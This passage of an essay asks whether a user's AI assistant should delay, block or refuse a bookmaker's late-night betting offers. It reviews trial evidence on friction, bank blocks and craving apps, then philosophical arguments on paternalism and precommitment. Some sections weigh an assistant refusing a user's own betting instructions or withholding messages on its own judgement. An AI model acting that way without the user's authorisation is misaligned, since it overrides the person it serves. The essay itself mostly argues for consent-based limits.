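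If the assistant should step in only against timed targeting, then p must be the probability that both Dana is in a moment of weakness and the bookmaker is targeting it. If the chances of these are 30% and 60% and they are independent, p is 18%, which is still enough to justify the delay. The ten-week log would raise p to 29%, but the block would remain unjustified even if the assistant were certain that the bookmaker was targeting Dana's weakness.

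A seller can change how much a user loses when an assistant delays an offer. Dana's free bet expires in 30 minutes, so she could still use it after a ten-minute delay, but not if the assistant held it overnight. If bookmakers cut the countdown to five minutes, she would miss the offer even with the ten-minute delay.

The rule also needs accurate probabilities. Wyant and colleagues found that their model's raw probabilities didn't match how often people drank, and had to correct them. They advise against sorting people into "lapse" and "no lapse" in their own application, and note that the best cut-off depends on how harmful a missed lapse is compared with a false alarm.

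False alarms probably do more harm as they become more frequent, because people start to ignore them. *A randomised feasibility trial of VR-enhanced cue exposure therapy* describes a plan for a trial with cocaine users that limits alerts. When a wristband detects a pattern that suggests a craving, the phone only asks whether the person is having one, at most three times a day and never twice within two hours. Dana's assistant could do the same, but "I'm fine" at 00:40 would be weak evidence, because people in a hot state tend to underestimate how much it is changing what they want.

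In some cases, the assistant doesn't need to detect a weak moment. If Dana never wants promotions from bookmakers, she loses nothing when the assistant deletes one, whatever state she is in. C is then zero, which makes the threshold zero too.

### The record a persuader would want

To judge Dana's state, the assistant might keep a record of when she sleeps, drinks, loses money and gives in to temptation. This is the information a persuader would most want. Her bookmaker already has much of it in her betting record, but it can't see her accounts with other bookmakers or how she feels about her gambling. Survey answers on those two subjects improved the model by Heirene and colleagues the most. The assistant could know both, so a leak could give the bookmaker the information it lacks.

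Monitoring can expose other people too. In the study of call and text logs, participants described an average of 26 contacts each, including whether those people drank and whether they supported the participant's recovery. The researchers excluded some participants who had deleted all their calls and texts or wouldn't describe their contacts. Even with this information, the AUROC was 0.59, where 0.5 is chance.

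The assistant should therefore leave most of this data alone. It would learn more by asking Dana a few questions than by reading a log of everyone she has called. Her answers would be sensitive too, but she would know what she had disclosed and could decline to answer.

Processing the data on Dana's phone would reduce the remaining risk. If the model runs there and the raw data never leaves, no company holds a central database of its users' weak moments that it could sell or lose to hackers. Some of the detection needs little computing power. The trained detectors in the chatbot study included language models that are small by current standards, and they beat much larger ones that had no special training. On-device processing offers less protection against a partner who knows Dana's passcode or a software update that starts sending the data elsewhere.

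Deleting data quickly limits what any of these people could find. It also seems to reduce accuracy only slightly, at least for lasting vulnerabilities, since Heirene and colleagues found that 30 days of betting data worked about as well as six months. Detecting targeting takes longer, but the assistant doesn't have to keep the details. It needs only four counts from the ten-week log: losing nights with and without an offer, and winning nights with and without one. It could update these each morning and delete the rest.

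Even with both measures in place, if the assistant delays offers only when it thinks Dana is weak, a bookmaker who can see when she opens them can work out from the delays when she is weak. The assistant could hide this pattern by delaying some offers at random. Or it could deliver every betting promotion at the same time each day, say 5 p.m., which would reveal nothing about her state and wouldn't require the assistant to monitor it.

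## What could an assistant do, and do such protections work?

Delivering every betting promotion at 5 p.m. is only one of the things Dana's assistant could do about the bookmaker's messages. The main options, roughly from lightest to heaviest, are:

| Response | What the assistant needs access to | What Dana sees |
|---|---|---|
| Label the message | Her notifications | The offer, with a note that it came an hour after she lost £200 |
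| Hold it until a set time | The power to withhold notifications | Nothing until 5 p.m., when this offer has expired |
| Ask one question | The screen, when she taps the offer | "Do you want to bet any more tonight?" |
| Restate a goal | The screen, and a record of what she has told it | "On Sunday you said £50 a week was your limit" |
| Add a waiting period | Control over opening the app or paying | A ten-minute countdown, then the app |
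| Refuse to carry out the purchase | Only its own actions | "I won't place this bet tonight" |
| Block the sender | Her texts, emails, calls and notifications | No promotions from this bookmaker at any hour |
| Contact a chosen person | Her contacts, and permission given in advance | A notice that it has messaged her sister |

The order is only rough, since blocking a bookmaker whose offers she never wants might bother Dana less than a ten-minute wait every Saturday. If the assistant refused to place a bet, she could still open the app and place it herself. To stop her, the assistant would need some control over the app or her payments, which she would have to grant and her phone or bank would have to support.

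Most of these responses already exist in some form. *Probing How Users Interact with Turn-Level Design Frictions for AI Chatbots* (2026) lists prompts about people's goals before they continue, delays that let them undo an action, and blank screens before an app opens. *Citizens Versus the Internet* suggests receiving messages only at set times, partly because unpredictable notifications can make checking a phone a strong habit.

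No long trial seems to have tested an AI assistant that shields its user from sellers. Of the 32 studies of digital overuse in the review *Digital Behavior Change Interventions for Digital Overuse*, only five used friction and four used blocking or removal. The nearest evidence comes from banks, betting sites and phone apps.

### Labels, questions and reminders

*Beyond Tools* (2025), an interview study of heavy users of AI chatbots, describes two people who consulted a chatbot about impulse purchases. One already knew that the purchase was irrational, wanted to hear it from "another being", and didn't buy. The other asked a chatbot instead of his friends because he expected it to help him justify buying. If Dana's assistant asks her an open question at 00:40, it could help her resist the purchase or help her justify it. Restating a limit she set on Sunday gives it less opportunity to flatter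 her.

The Behavioural Insights Team, a British organisation that applies psychology to public policy, has tested simple messages on a much larger scale. Its *Financial institutions as harm reducers* (2026) describes a randomised trial with 9,701 Danske Bank customers who had each spent at least £150 on gambling in 30 days. Some got a message in the bank's app about its free tools for managing gambling, some got one asking how much they thought they spent each month, and the rest got nothing.

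Of the customers sent a message, 64% opened it. But only 1.1% of the first group and 0.8% of the second set a spending limit or block, compared with 1.0% of those who got no message. Over 11 weeks, gambling deposits were 1.2% and 3.0% lower in the two message groups, differences that could easily be due to chance. The report's summary says both messages slightly increased the use of the tools, but in its figures, use was higher only in the first group.

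This trial can't show whether limits and blocks work, because hardly anyone set one. It does suggest that people can read a sensible message and not act on it. The researchers think the main barrier was the effort of setting up the tools, and recommend letting customers set them up in the app without contacting staff.

Two earlier trials support that diagnosis. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Can behavioural insights be used to reduce risky play in online environments?* (2018), written for GambleAware, reports on messages to at-risk customers of Sky Betting and Gaming and bet365. Messages that made it easier to reach the tools for setting deposit limits and taking breaks got more customers to use them than the companies' usual messages did. Telling customers that they gambled more riskily than other people didn't help. The trials aimed to increase use of the tools, so they are weaker evidence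 about how much people lost.

An assistant could therefore help Dana more by setting a limit for her than by recommending one. Betting sites often make this harder than necessary. According to *Dark patterns in online gambling*, customers may have to take several steps to set a deposit limit, and often have to contact customer support to close an account permanently. An assistant that can operate apps could do all of this for Dana after asking her once, on a quiet afternoon.

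*Context matters*, a synthesis of interview studies, reports that gamblers and venue staff largely considered both automated and human interruptions to gambling ineffective, though some managers disagreed. These opinions are weak evidence of whether interruptions work, and a casino's pop-up may be easier to ignore than one from Dana's own assistant. But the assistant's label would still have to be short. *The Impact of Response Latency and Task Type on Human-LLM Interaction* (2026) cites a study of coloured highlights that flagged doubtful claims in a text. Readers skimmed when there was too little friction and felt burdened when there was too much.

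A message in the user's own words might be harder to dismiss. A manager at the digital bank Monzo said that many customers were controlling the urge to gamble by reading notes they had written to themselves in its app, according to Focus Gaming News' *Monzo sees rise in use of gambling block function in the UK*. The Behavioural Insights Team's 2018 report similarly proposed a recorded message that gamblers would hear after passing a preset limit. Neither is evidence that such messages reduce losses, but an assistant could easily test the idea.

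### Making people wait

The app one sec imposes a wait, six seconds by default, before opening any app the user has selected for this, then asks whether they still want to open it. Haliburton, Grüning and colleagues (2024), in *A Longitudinal In-the-Wild Investigation of Design Frictions to Prevent Smartphone Overuse*, analysed an average of 13.4 weeks of records from each of 1,039 users. Users abandoned 33% of their 1.3 million attempts to open these apps, and they tried less often over time.

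Everyone in the study had chosen to install one sec, and there was no comparison group, so some of them might have cut down anyway. Haliburton and colleagues also describe an earlier experiment in which the offer to turn back reduced use more than the rest of the app's design did. A countdown with a "Not tonight" button might therefore help Dana more than a countdown alone.

More than 80% of the attempts were to open social media apps, and only 0.3% were to open shopping apps. People lose very little by turning back from Instagram, but Dana would give up what looks like a chance to recover £200. In *Probing the Role of Digital Payment Solutions in Gambling Behavior*, a problem gambler in a focus group said of payment apps, "It doesn't matter if it took five minutes or ten", but thought it might be different for people who gamble less. A ten-minute delay may therefore work better for Dana,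 who is usually in control, than for someone with a severe gambling disorder.

The app Wellspent shows users a full-screen reminder when they pass the time limit they set for an app. They can also mark "Danger Zones", such as the hour before bed, when the reminders become more prominent. Users who know their weak hours therefore don't need software to detect them.

In *Promoting Self-Regulated Social Media Use on Smartphones With a Mobile Intervention App*, Mertens, Brockmeier and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 70 people to use the Wellspent app or carry on as normal. Over three weeks, Wellspent users' daily time on their most problematic app fell by about 29 minutes relative to the comparison group. But the results include screen times for only 45 people, and those with Wellspent started at 77 minutes a day, compared with 59 for the others, so some of the fall could be heavy users returning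 towards their normal level. Problematic social media use, the trial's main measure, did not clearly improve, and 26% of participants dropped out.

For ordinary shopping, the assistant could let Dana buy the coat at midnight and rely on her legal cooling-off period instead. At breakfast it could ask whether she still wants the coat and, if not, cancel the order. She would keep any sale price that ended at midnight but make her final decision when rested. Many people change their minds that quickly, as the Chinese retailer's returns showed. This can't work for the free bet, because the legal right to cancel doesn't cover gambling.

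Phones and banks already interrupt some suspected scams before money leaves the victim's account. Some Android phones can analyse a call live and warn the user if the caller sounds like a fraudster. Since October 2024, British banks have been able to hold a suspicious payment for up to 72 extra hours. A transfer to a thief, like a losing bet, is hard to reverse, so the hold has to come before the payment goes through.

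Fraud is only partly comparable to gambling. Someone who learns that "the bank's fraud team" was a thief will usually be grateful for the delay, because she never wanted to give a thief her money, but Dana knows who the bookmaker is and may still want to bet. Fraudsters also work against warnings, often by staying on the phone and coaching victims to ignore them or lie to the bank about what a payment is for.

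### Blocks, limits and other people

Of the eight responses, blocking the sender has the best evidence, because bettors who turned off direct marketing in the randomised trial spent less. Blocking payments also stops bets that no message prompted.

A bank's gambling block relies on a code that identifies the type of business taking a card payment. If the code is for gambling, the bank refuses the payment. Monzo warns that payments with the wrong code still get through. A block on one bank's cards also can't stop bets paid for in cash, through an e-wallet or from an account at another bank.

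The delay before a customer can remove a block matters as much as the block itself. Money and Mental Health found that five of eight firms had such a delay, while customers of the other three could turn the block off and gamble at once, which made it "more like a light switch than a lock". Several banks now make customers wait 48 hours, according to GamCare's *Everything You Need to Know About Bank Gambling Blocks*. If Dana switched off a block with that delay at 00:40 on Sunday, she couldn't bet with that card until Tuesday.

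Monzo now lets customers choose a delay of up to a year. GamCare's *Monzo blocks £9 million in gambling transactions in 2024 alone* puts the average choice at ten months, up from three months. Focus Gaming News had reported that 75% of customers chose 48 hours. The two figures can't describe the same customers at the same time, because if three-quarters chose two days and everyone else chose a year, the average would be only about three months.

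According to GamCare, the bank blocks about £800,000 of gambling payments a month. Monzo's website gives a figure of more than 275,000 customers with active blocks, fewer than 10% of whom turn them off. If both figures describe roughly the same period, the bank blocks about £3 per customer per month:

£800,000 ÷ 275,000 ≈ £2.91

So most of these customers rarely try to gamble with their Monzo card. They may have stopped gambling, or they may be paying another way. The £800,000 doesn't measure money saved, because a customer who tries the same £50 deposit four times could add £200 to the total.

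Most existing blocks apply around the clock, which may be more than Dana needs. The Behavioural Insights Team has suggested letting customers block gambling for certain periods. A block from 11 p.m. to 8 a.m. would still let her bet on Saturday afternoons, and the assistant wouldn't have to judge how tired she was.

The evidence on deposit limits is mixed. The Danske Bank report cites a survey in which 80% of people who used gambling management tools said they had cut back. It also cites systematic reviews that found no strong evidence that deposit limits alone reduce harm. Both findings could be right, because people often set limits when they have already decided to gamble less. In *How structural changes in online gambling are shaping the contemporary experiences*, gamblers who had sought treatment said the tools' effects were usually short-lived, partly because they could easily change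 their limits or open new accounts.

A limit with one bookmaker doesn't restrict what Dana spends with the next. *Context matters* reports that gamblers saw more value in spending limits that covered several sites, because they couldn't get round them by switching sites. An assistant with access to all her accounts could apply a single £50 limit to her total spending. It would have to avoid building up a record of her weaknesses that a persuader would want, so it might keep only a running total for the week.

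Sweden's national self-exclusion scheme, Spelpaus, lets people bar themselves from every licensed gambling operator at once. But in *Nationwide, Multioperator Self-Exclusion and Psychiatric Comorbidity in Patients with Gambling Disorder*, patients who gambled despite self-excluding did so most often on unregistered sites, which the scheme doesn't cover. They were also more likely to have other psychiatric conditions than those who didn't get round it. All the patients studied were in treatment for gambling, so people for whom self-exclusion had worked well were probably underrepresented.

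According to the same study, it is doubtful that anyone could build a filter that accurately detects illegal gambling sites without blocking harmless ones. An AI assistant might do better, because it can read a page instead of checking its address against a list. But a gambler could still get around it by using another phone.

There is much less evidence about alerting a person the user has chosen. The Sibstar payment card blocks gambling and lets its owner invite a supporter, according to *Block Gambling Through Your Bank Account 2026* by Gamban, which sells blocking software. The 2018 report for GambleAware proposed telling selected friends or relatives when someone's gambling passed a set threshold. Neither source shows how such alerts affect people's gambling. A false alarm would tell Dana's sister something Dana can't take back. So even if Dana wants her sister's help, she might prefer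 that her sister has to approve any change to her limits but never hears about individual bets.

### Offering help at the moment of craving

In *GamblingLess*, Dowling, Merkouris and colleagues (2025) report a trial of GamblingLess: In-The-Moment, the app that asks gamblers about their cravings three times a day. In the trial, 192 Australians who wanted help with their gambling used the app for 28 days. When someone seemed vulnerable, the app randomly offered or withheld one of its exercises, so the researchers could compare the same person's moments with and without an exercise.

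The trial found no difference in gambling, cravings or confidence between moments with and without the app's offer of help. Participants gambled rarely, which made an effect hard to detect, and answering questions may have helped even when the app offered nothing else. When the researchers combined each day's answers, the help did seem to reduce craving and increase confidence. But participants answered only 27 (32%) of the 84 questions they should have received.

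Six months later, 66% had recovered or improved. This result had no control group, and people tend to seek help when things are at their worst, so many would have improved anyway. Those who completed more exercises were no more likely to improve, which is another reason to doubt that the exercises caused the change.

A sister app, Gambling Habit Hacker, had similar results with 174 people. It helps gamblers plan how to stick to a spending limit they have set, so it is the closest match to an assistant that reminds Dana of her goal. *Acceptability of the content and functionality of a just-in-time adaptive intervention* (Rodda, Merkouris and colleagues, 2025) reports that the help made no significant difference to whether people kept to their limits. Participants answered only 30% of the questions, although they were paid a dollar for each answer and a bonus for answering most of them.

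Smoking apps have done better. *Just-in-Time Adaptive Intervention for Smoking Cessation in Low-Income Adults* (Hébert, Kendzor and colleagues, 2025) compared Smart-T, an app that tailors its messages to the risk of a lapse, with an ordinary quitting app among 454 smokers. Both groups got free nicotine replacement and answered the same kinds of questions. When their risk was high, Smart-T users got a message asking whether they would have a piece of nicotine gum or a lozenge right then.

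After 26 weeks, breath tests confirmed that 16.4% of the Smart-T group hadn't smoked for a week, compared with 10.0% of the others. The trial counted anyone who dropped out, about 27% of participants, as still smoking. The result was barely statistically significant, and with one fewer confirmed quitter in the Smart-T group, the simple comparison wouldn't have been. Differences in longer periods without smoking also favored the Smart-T group but were not significant.

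A smaller British trial of the app Quit Sense, *An Automated, Online Feasibility Randomized Controlled Trial of a Just-In-Time Adaptive Intervention*, reported confirmed six-month quit rates of 11.5% (12 people) with the app and 2.9% (three people) without it. The researchers confirmed quitting with posted saliva samples, but the return rate for usable samples was only 39%. About 38% of the people offered the app installed it, set a quit date and used it for more than a week.

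Neither smoking trial compared well-timed help with the same help at random times, so the apps might have worked for reasons other than timing. Smart-T also had a useful response to cravings, because gum relieves them. An assistant has no equivalent for someone who wants £200 back. *Beyond the current state of just-in-time adaptive interventions in mental health*, a review of similar apps, concluded that it was too early to say whether they improve on existing treatments.

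### Better off, or just betting elsewhere?

Most of these studies measure what people did on one app or with one bank card. To tell whether an assistant helped Dana, researchers would also need to know what she spent elsewhere and whether she was glad it stepped in.

Suppose a block stops Dana from depositing £100 a month with her usual card, and she deposits £70 from another account instead. The first bank would record £100 of prevented gambling, although her deposits had fallen by only £30. If she moved to an unlicensed site with no spending limits, she might be worse off. Monzo reports on its website that more than half of block users had spent less or nothing on gambling since turning it on. This is encouraging, but many people turn on a block because they have already decided to stop, and without a comparison group nobody can tell how much of the decrease the block caused.

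Changes in behaviour don't always make people feel better. Mertens and colleagues report no overall effect on well-being, mood or stress in the Wellspent trial, although stress fell among app users who began with the most problematic phone use. Half an hour less on Instagram may not matter much to most people, but spending £100 less could matter a lot to a gambler who is behind on her rent, even if her mood scores didn't change.

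Some evidence suggests that people welcome these interruptions. In the third week of the Wellspent trial, when using the app was optional, 25 of the 32 people still in that group kept using it. But one found the constant notifications annoying when enjoying social media in moderation. Few Monzo customers turn off their gambling blocks, which also suggests approval, although customers who gamble from another account have no reason to turn them off.

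Self-reports can also be badly wrong. In the Smart-T trial, about 37% of the people who answered said they hadn't smoked in the past week, but breath tests confirmed this for only 19%. The gambling apps relied mostly on self-reports, with no equivalent of a breath test.

An assistant could provide better evidence than any of these studies. If Dana agreed, it could randomly choose which late-night offers to deliver immediately and which to hold, then compare her total losses across all her accounts in the days after each. It could also ask her once a month whether to keep holding such offers, so that her answer wouldn't depend on the result of a single match.

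### Why protections wear off

People get used to pauses. In the one sec data, users turned back on a smaller share of their attempts to open an app as time went on. One user said the wait "is no longer an inconvenience" and had become less effective. But others said they no longer needed to turn back because they now opened apps only when they had a reason to.

A pause can therefore stop a smaller share of attempts over time even as use falls. Suppose someone at first tries to open Instagram 20 times a day and turns back ten times. Later she tries ten times and turns back twice. The pause now stops 20% of her attempts instead of 50%, but she opens the app eight times a day instead of ten. To see whether a delay was still helping Dana, the assistant should look at how much she was betting late at night, not how often she sat through the countdown.

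The Wellspent reminders didn't lose their effect during the two weeks the researchers observed. People stopped using the app within a minute after 33% of reminders in the first week and 34% in the second. Two weeks is too short to show whether the same reminder would still work after a year.

People also turn protections off. About 27% of one sec users stopped using it for two days or more at least once. They tried to open their chosen apps more and more in the hours before a gap, and gaps were most likely to start on a Friday. If Dana did the same, her protection would be most likely to lapse just before the weekend's matches.

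*Restoring Engagement in Digital Self-Control Tools Using Nudge Reconfiguration Prompts* (Peña--Albert, Ingram and colleagues, 2026) found that 53% of people who checked in daily with the app Detox had turned off its reminders or set them never to appear. But when the app asked some of these people to set the reminders up again, 46% agreed. An assistant could do the same on a weekday afternoon, and ask Dana in advance whether she wants a delay before any change that weakens her limits.

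Researchers disagree about whether the people most at risk avoid these tools. *Acceptability and Perceived Usefulness of a Digital Gambling Harm Minimization Tool* says uptake remains low, partly because customers think the tools are only for people with gambling problems. But *Gamblers' use of measures to prevent gambling problems and reduce harm* found that high spenders were more likely than others to set loss limits, take breaks and exclude themselves permanently. An earlier study it cites found that high spenders had less faith in such measures.

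These findings are compatible if people tend not to use such protections until they are already in trouble. By then they may have several accounts and a strong habit of getting round limits, as the Swedish patients did. An assistant that offered to hold promotions as an ordinary phone setting, like silencing calls at night, might reach people earlier because they wouldn't have to think of themselves as problem gamblers to turn it on.

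Sellers can adapt too, and their software might do so without anyone intending it. If the assistant held back notifications, a bookmaker's system trained to increase deposits could learn to send emails instead. If the assistant held back emails as well, the free bet could appear in the app when Dana next opened it. A bookmaker could also put an offer in the same message as a withdrawal confirmation, so that blocking one meant missing the other. An AI assistant could handle this better than a simple filter by passing on the confirmation without the offer.

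Offers inside the app are harder to stop, because the assistant would have to watch Dana's screen while she used the app. A limit on payments would avoid this problem, since she has to deposit money before she can lose more, however the offer reaches her. The bookmaker's best response might be to encourage her to use an e-wallet that the assistant can't see, or to leave her winnings in her betting account, where she can bet them again without making a payment.

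## Is it paternalistic for an assistant to step in?

An assistant that limits Dana's payments as well as her bookmaker's messages would protect her better, but it would also be interfering with Dana. The argument for letting it do so goes roughly like this:

1. Some choices that Dana makes in a moment of weakness are not fully her own.
2. Her bookmaker is exploiting this.
3. Her assistant can reduce the exploitation at little cost to her.
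4. So the assistant may step in, and perhaps it should.

Dana can judge an offer worse than usual and still be choosing for herself, just as a tired chess player who blunders still makes her own move. Choices can be more or less voluntary. Drink, a sleepless night or a strong craving probably makes them less so, but a late hour alone may have very little effect. Some of Dana's midnight bets may be less than fully voluntary while others are exactly what she wants, and her assistant often can't tell which are which.

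Exploitation is hard to establish, since nobody outside the company knows why the message came at 00:40. But the case for shielding doesn't depend heavily on it, because Dana could have lost just as much if she had opened the app unprompted, and a spending limit would have helped her just as much. Exploitation does affect whose objections count. If the bookmaker picked that moment because she was upset, it has little basis for objecting when her assistant discards the message, although Dana could still object.

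How much stepping in burdens a user depends on what the assistant does. A label takes a second to read, but blocking all betting until morning could spoil an evening she was enjoying.

Even if all three claims were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. A neighbour who heard Dana swearing at the football could use the same argument to justify climbing in through her window and taking her phone. The neighbour would have no right to do this, even if every claim were true. The argument also needs the premise that Dana has authorised the assistant to step in. If she has, it clearly may. It also should, because it agreed to hold her betting offers and would let her down by passing one on.

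### What counts as paternalism

In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, Gerald Dworkin suggests that a person acts paternalistically when they interfere with someone else's liberty or autonomy, without that person's consent, and only because they believe it will improve that person's welfare or promote their interests, values or good. On this definition, an assistant is paternalistic if it holds Dana's offers because it has concluded that she bets too much, but not if it holds them because she asked it to.

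Philosophers usually distinguish soft from hard paternalism with an example from John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), in which a man is about to cross an unsafe bridge and there is no time to warn him. Mill thought anyone could seize him and turn him back without really infringing his liberty, because "he does not desire to fall into the river". In Dworkin's version, the man speaks only Japanese, so a bystander can't explain the danger. A soft paternalist would hold him just long enough to find out whether he knows the bridge is unsafe, and would then let him cross if he wanted to, even if he meant to die. A hard paternalist would sometimes stop him anyway.

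The philosopher Joel Feinberg, who introduced these terms, defended soft paternalism. *Mill versus Paternalism* (Arneson, 1980) quotes his view that the state may prevent people from harming themselves only if their conduct is "substantially nonvoluntary", or temporarily, to find out whether it is. Arneson's *Joel Feinberg and the Justification of Hard Paternalism* describes Feinberg as holding that if a choice is voluntary enough, the harm it does to the chooser is never a good reason for a criminal ban.

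Mill's bridge example is an imperfect fit for Dana's case, because he treats a risk of harm differently from a certain harm. When there is only a risk, he thinks others should warn the person and not stop him, unless he is a child, delirious, or in "some state of excitement or absorption" that prevents him from thinking properly. A free bet is a risk, and Dana knows that bets can lose, so under Mill's general rule she should get a warning. Someone chasing a loss may be absorbed in this sense, but Mill lists the exception alongside childhood and delirium, so he presumably meant something stronger than being up late and annoyed.

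A ten-minute delay looks like the bystander's brief grip on the man's arm. But *Paternalism and Deliberation* (2025) points out that waiting periods aren't purely soft paternalism, because they also delay people who have already thought carefully about their choice. Dana's assistant could partly fix this by exempting bets she plans in advance. If she decided on Saturday afternoon to put £10 on the late match, she could tell the assistant then and bet that night without waiting.

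Thaddeus Pope, a legal scholar, argues that Feinberg stretched soft paternalism to cover restrictions that are really hard paternalism. An assistant could easily do the same, since almost any choice that turns out badly can look afterwards as though the person wasn't thinking straight. If it treats Dana's wish to bet at midnight as proof that she isn't thinking straight, it will never have to respect her choice to bet at that hour.

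### Restraining the seller or the user

An assistant that deletes a bookmaker's message to Dana seems to restrain the bookmaker, not Dana. Bookmakers have no right to her attention, and few people call spam filters paternalistic for discarding messages.

An assistant can be paternalistic toward a user even if it restrains only the persuader. A ban on making cigarettes restricts manufacturers, but Dworkin calls it "impure" paternalism because it protects smokers from a harm they would have accepted. He also counts withholding information from someone who has a right to it as interfering with them.

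A secretary who throws away the wine catalogues in his manager's post is doing his job if she asked him to, but if he does it because he thinks she drinks too much, he is being paternalistic, even though he has only blocked mail from wine merchants. A spam filter is acceptable because its owner wanted it, as the manager did in the first case, and can look in the spam folder.

Dana's held messages should therefore go in a folder she can find. If she can open it at 00:45, holding the offer barely restricts her. But if she can't open it until 5 p.m., the free bet will have expired, so holding the message has the same effect as deleting it. The assistant should block her access like this only if she agreed to it in advance.

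This defence fails when Dana tells the assistant to do something. If she taps the offer and asks it to deposit £50, the assistant can't justify refusing by pointing to the bookmaker, because it would be frustrating Dana's own instruction. Someone might reply that declining to help isn't interference, just as a friend who won't drive Dana to a casino isn't preventing her from going.

That reply works as long as Dana can easily open the app and pay by herself. It works less well the more she depends on the assistant, for example if she is blind and uses it to operate every app on her phone. A friend also has her own conscience and her own car, whereas the assistant is there to act for Dana. It therefore needs a better reason to refuse Dana than to refuse her bookmaker, and the best reason is that she had told it to refuse such requests.

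### Ulysses and the earlier self

She may have told the assistant last week to step in, though, and now be telling it not to. The classic example is Ulysses, who wanted to hear the Sirens' song, which lured sailors to their deaths. He had his crew block their ears with wax and tie him to the mast, and ordered them to tie him tighter if he begged to be freed.

The social theorist Jon Elster made this the model of precommitment in *Ulysses and the Sirens* (1979). On his account, people bind themselves when they act now to make a later decision more likely, by setting up some process in the outside world. A limit that Dana's assistant enforces would count, but a private resolution to bet less wouldn't, because only Dana would be holding herself to it.

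Hardly anyone thinks the crew should have obeyed Ulysses when he changed his mind, but overriding Dana is harder to justify. The Sirens' song was deadly, Ulysses knew when the danger would begin and end, and he gave up very little by being tied up, since he still got to hear it. Dana's next bet probably won't ruin her, and she may have a good reason to place it.

The argument for keeping to the earlier instruction is still strong. Dana set her limit for this situation, so when she asks the assistant to lift it at 00:40, she is doing what she expected to do. If every later request cancelled an earlier limit, nobody could use an assistant to precommit to anything, and Dana would lose an option she values.

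On the other hand, Dana's earlier decision to set a limit has no authority over what she decides now. Someone who receives a promise can usually release the person who made it. If Dana promised herself that she would bet no more than £50, she both made and received the promise, so it seems she can release herself whenever she likes.

The preferences people have when calm aren't always truer to what they care about. A woman may write in her birth plan that she doesn't want an epidural, then ask for one in labour. A midwife who held her to the plan would be cruel, because the woman now knows how much it hurts and could only guess before. Calm people underestimate strong feelings, so the instructions they leave for later can be badly informed. Similarly, a man who hasn't spoken to his brother for years may ring him only after two drinks, when he misses him. He would have stopped himself if sober,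 but it isn't obvious that he understands what he cares about better when he is sober.

An earlier decision may not have been made calmly. People may swear off gambling the morning after a bad loss, when they are ashamed and frightened about money. If Dana set her limit in that mood, her assistant would be enforcing a decision made under one strong feeling against a decision made under another. It could guard against this by asking her to confirm the limit on an ordinary weekday.

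In *Internal and External Paternalism*, the philosopher Nir Ben-Moshe suggests a more useful distinction than the one between calm and upset. Internal paternalism corrects someone's judgement by a standard from her own point of view, including that of her "true" or "ideal" self. External paternalism uses somebody else's standard. If Dana believes that rent comes before betting, holding her to that would be internal. Acting on the view that gambling is a waste of money would be external, unless she shared that view.

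A user-aligned assistant should never impose an outside standard on Dana, but a standard drawn from her own values can also go wrong. Dana values both being careful with money and betting on football. An assistant that claims to know which of these values reflects the real Dana could use that claim to justify almost any intervention.

None of these arguments gives one Dana permanent authority over the other, and a practical rule can avoid the need for it. Dana can tighten a limit immediately but has to wait until the next afternoon to loosen one. The limit then holds for the night, and she makes the final decision after she has slept, when she still remembers what it was like to want the bet. If she still wants to remove the limit, she can.

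How long Dana can bind herself is a separate problem. Mill opposed letting people sell themselves into slavery, and Dworkin describes Mill's argument as one for restricting autonomy now to protect it in the long run. A betting block that Dana could never undo would raise a milder version of the same problem, because she would be deciding for the person she will be in twenty years, but giving up only one activity. A block that expires after a year unless she renews it would give most of the protection without the permanent commitment.

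### Objections to being looked after

One long-standing argument against paternalism is that outsiders don't know what is good for someone else. Dworkin's 1972 essay *Paternalism* finds two arguments in Mill. One is about consequences, and Dworkin thinks it can create only a presumption against interfering, since outsiders will sometimes be right. The other treats free choice as valuable in itself, although even this allows some paternalism. Arneson's *Paternalism* (1998) gives a version of the argument about consequences that suits a product with millions of users, in which a policy of permitting paternalism may do more harm than good in the long run even if some interventions help.

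Paternalism is a powerful objection to an assistant that works out for itself what Dana needs. Even with a good detector, most of its alarms could be false, and it may not know that she spent all month saving the £200 for one big night. An assistant that follows her instructions needs to know only what she asked for. If she has given no instructions, the objection has no good answer, and the assistant should mostly leave her alone.

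Having someone else manage your decisions can also be insulting, even if they are right. In *Paternalism*, Suber (1999) traces the word to the Latin for "father" and says paternalists suppose they can make wiser decisions than the people they act for. When Singapore proposed a law that would let police freeze the bank accounts of people falling for scams, the journalist David Sun (2024) wrote in *How did S'pore end up needing 'nanny' laws to save scam victims* that anyone too stubborn to believe they had fallen for one would "have to be treated like a child".

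An assistant that steps in could also make users uncomfortable about being watched. *Behavior Latticing* (2026), which describes software that infers people's motives from what they do, warns that users may dislike how much such a system can tell about them, especially when its insights seem critical. "You seem upset, so I've hidden a message" would irritate most adults. "You asked me to hold betting offers until five" is less insulting because it refers to Dana's decision, not her mood. A rule that treats every betting offer alike, whatever her mood, involves no judgement of her.

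The objection about reliance is harder to answer. *Situating Vulnerability* (2026) describes how a system can gradually take over functions that used to belong to its user, who may be entirely satisfied. So asking Dana whether she likes her assistant wouldn't show whether she was getting worse at refusing offers without it. Some reliance is harmless, such as needing an alarm clock to wake up at six. But Dana needs to be able to refuse a bad bet in places her assistant can't reach, such as a casino.

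None of the evidence here directly shows that such assistants weaken self-control. Users of the app one sec tried to open distracting apps less often over time, which suggests the opposite, but that study had no comparison group. Researchers could test this by giving the assistant to a random half of a group of gamblers for six months, taking it away, and comparing how much the two halves then bet. If those who had used it bet more than the others, it would have weakened their self-control. If both halves bet the same amount, it would have had no lasting effect, good or bad.

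Some people would also get far more interruptions than others. Suppose an assistant pauses every purchase between midnight and 6 a.m. for 1,000 users. The 100 who work nights each buy ten things a month during those hours, and the other 900 buy one each:

night workers' share of pauses = (100 × 10) ÷ (100 × 10 + 900 × 1) ≈ 53%

A tenth of users would get more than half of the pauses, in what is for them the middle of the day. Timing the pauses by each person's sleep pattern would reduce the unfairness but require more monitoring. Letting people choose their own protected hours would avoid both problems.

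An assistant that looks for low balances, overdrafts or borrowing before payday will flag poorer users much more often. Some of that is reasonable, because losing £50 does more harm to someone who needs it for food. But two people could make the same bet in the same state of mind, and only the poorer one would have to explain herself. Better detection can't solve this, since the flags might be quite accurate. If users set their own limits, at least the people who are interrupted have decided that the interruptions are worth it.

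Even that choice may not be entirely free, because defaults steer people too. If assistants come with protection turned on, many users will never turn it off, and their leaving it on will be little evidence of what they want. The economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who popularised the idea of the nudge, argue that some steering is unavoidable because any way of presenting options makes people more likely to choose some of them. That is a fair reply to anyone who thinks delivering the message at 00:40 is neutral, but it doesn't show that either default is right.

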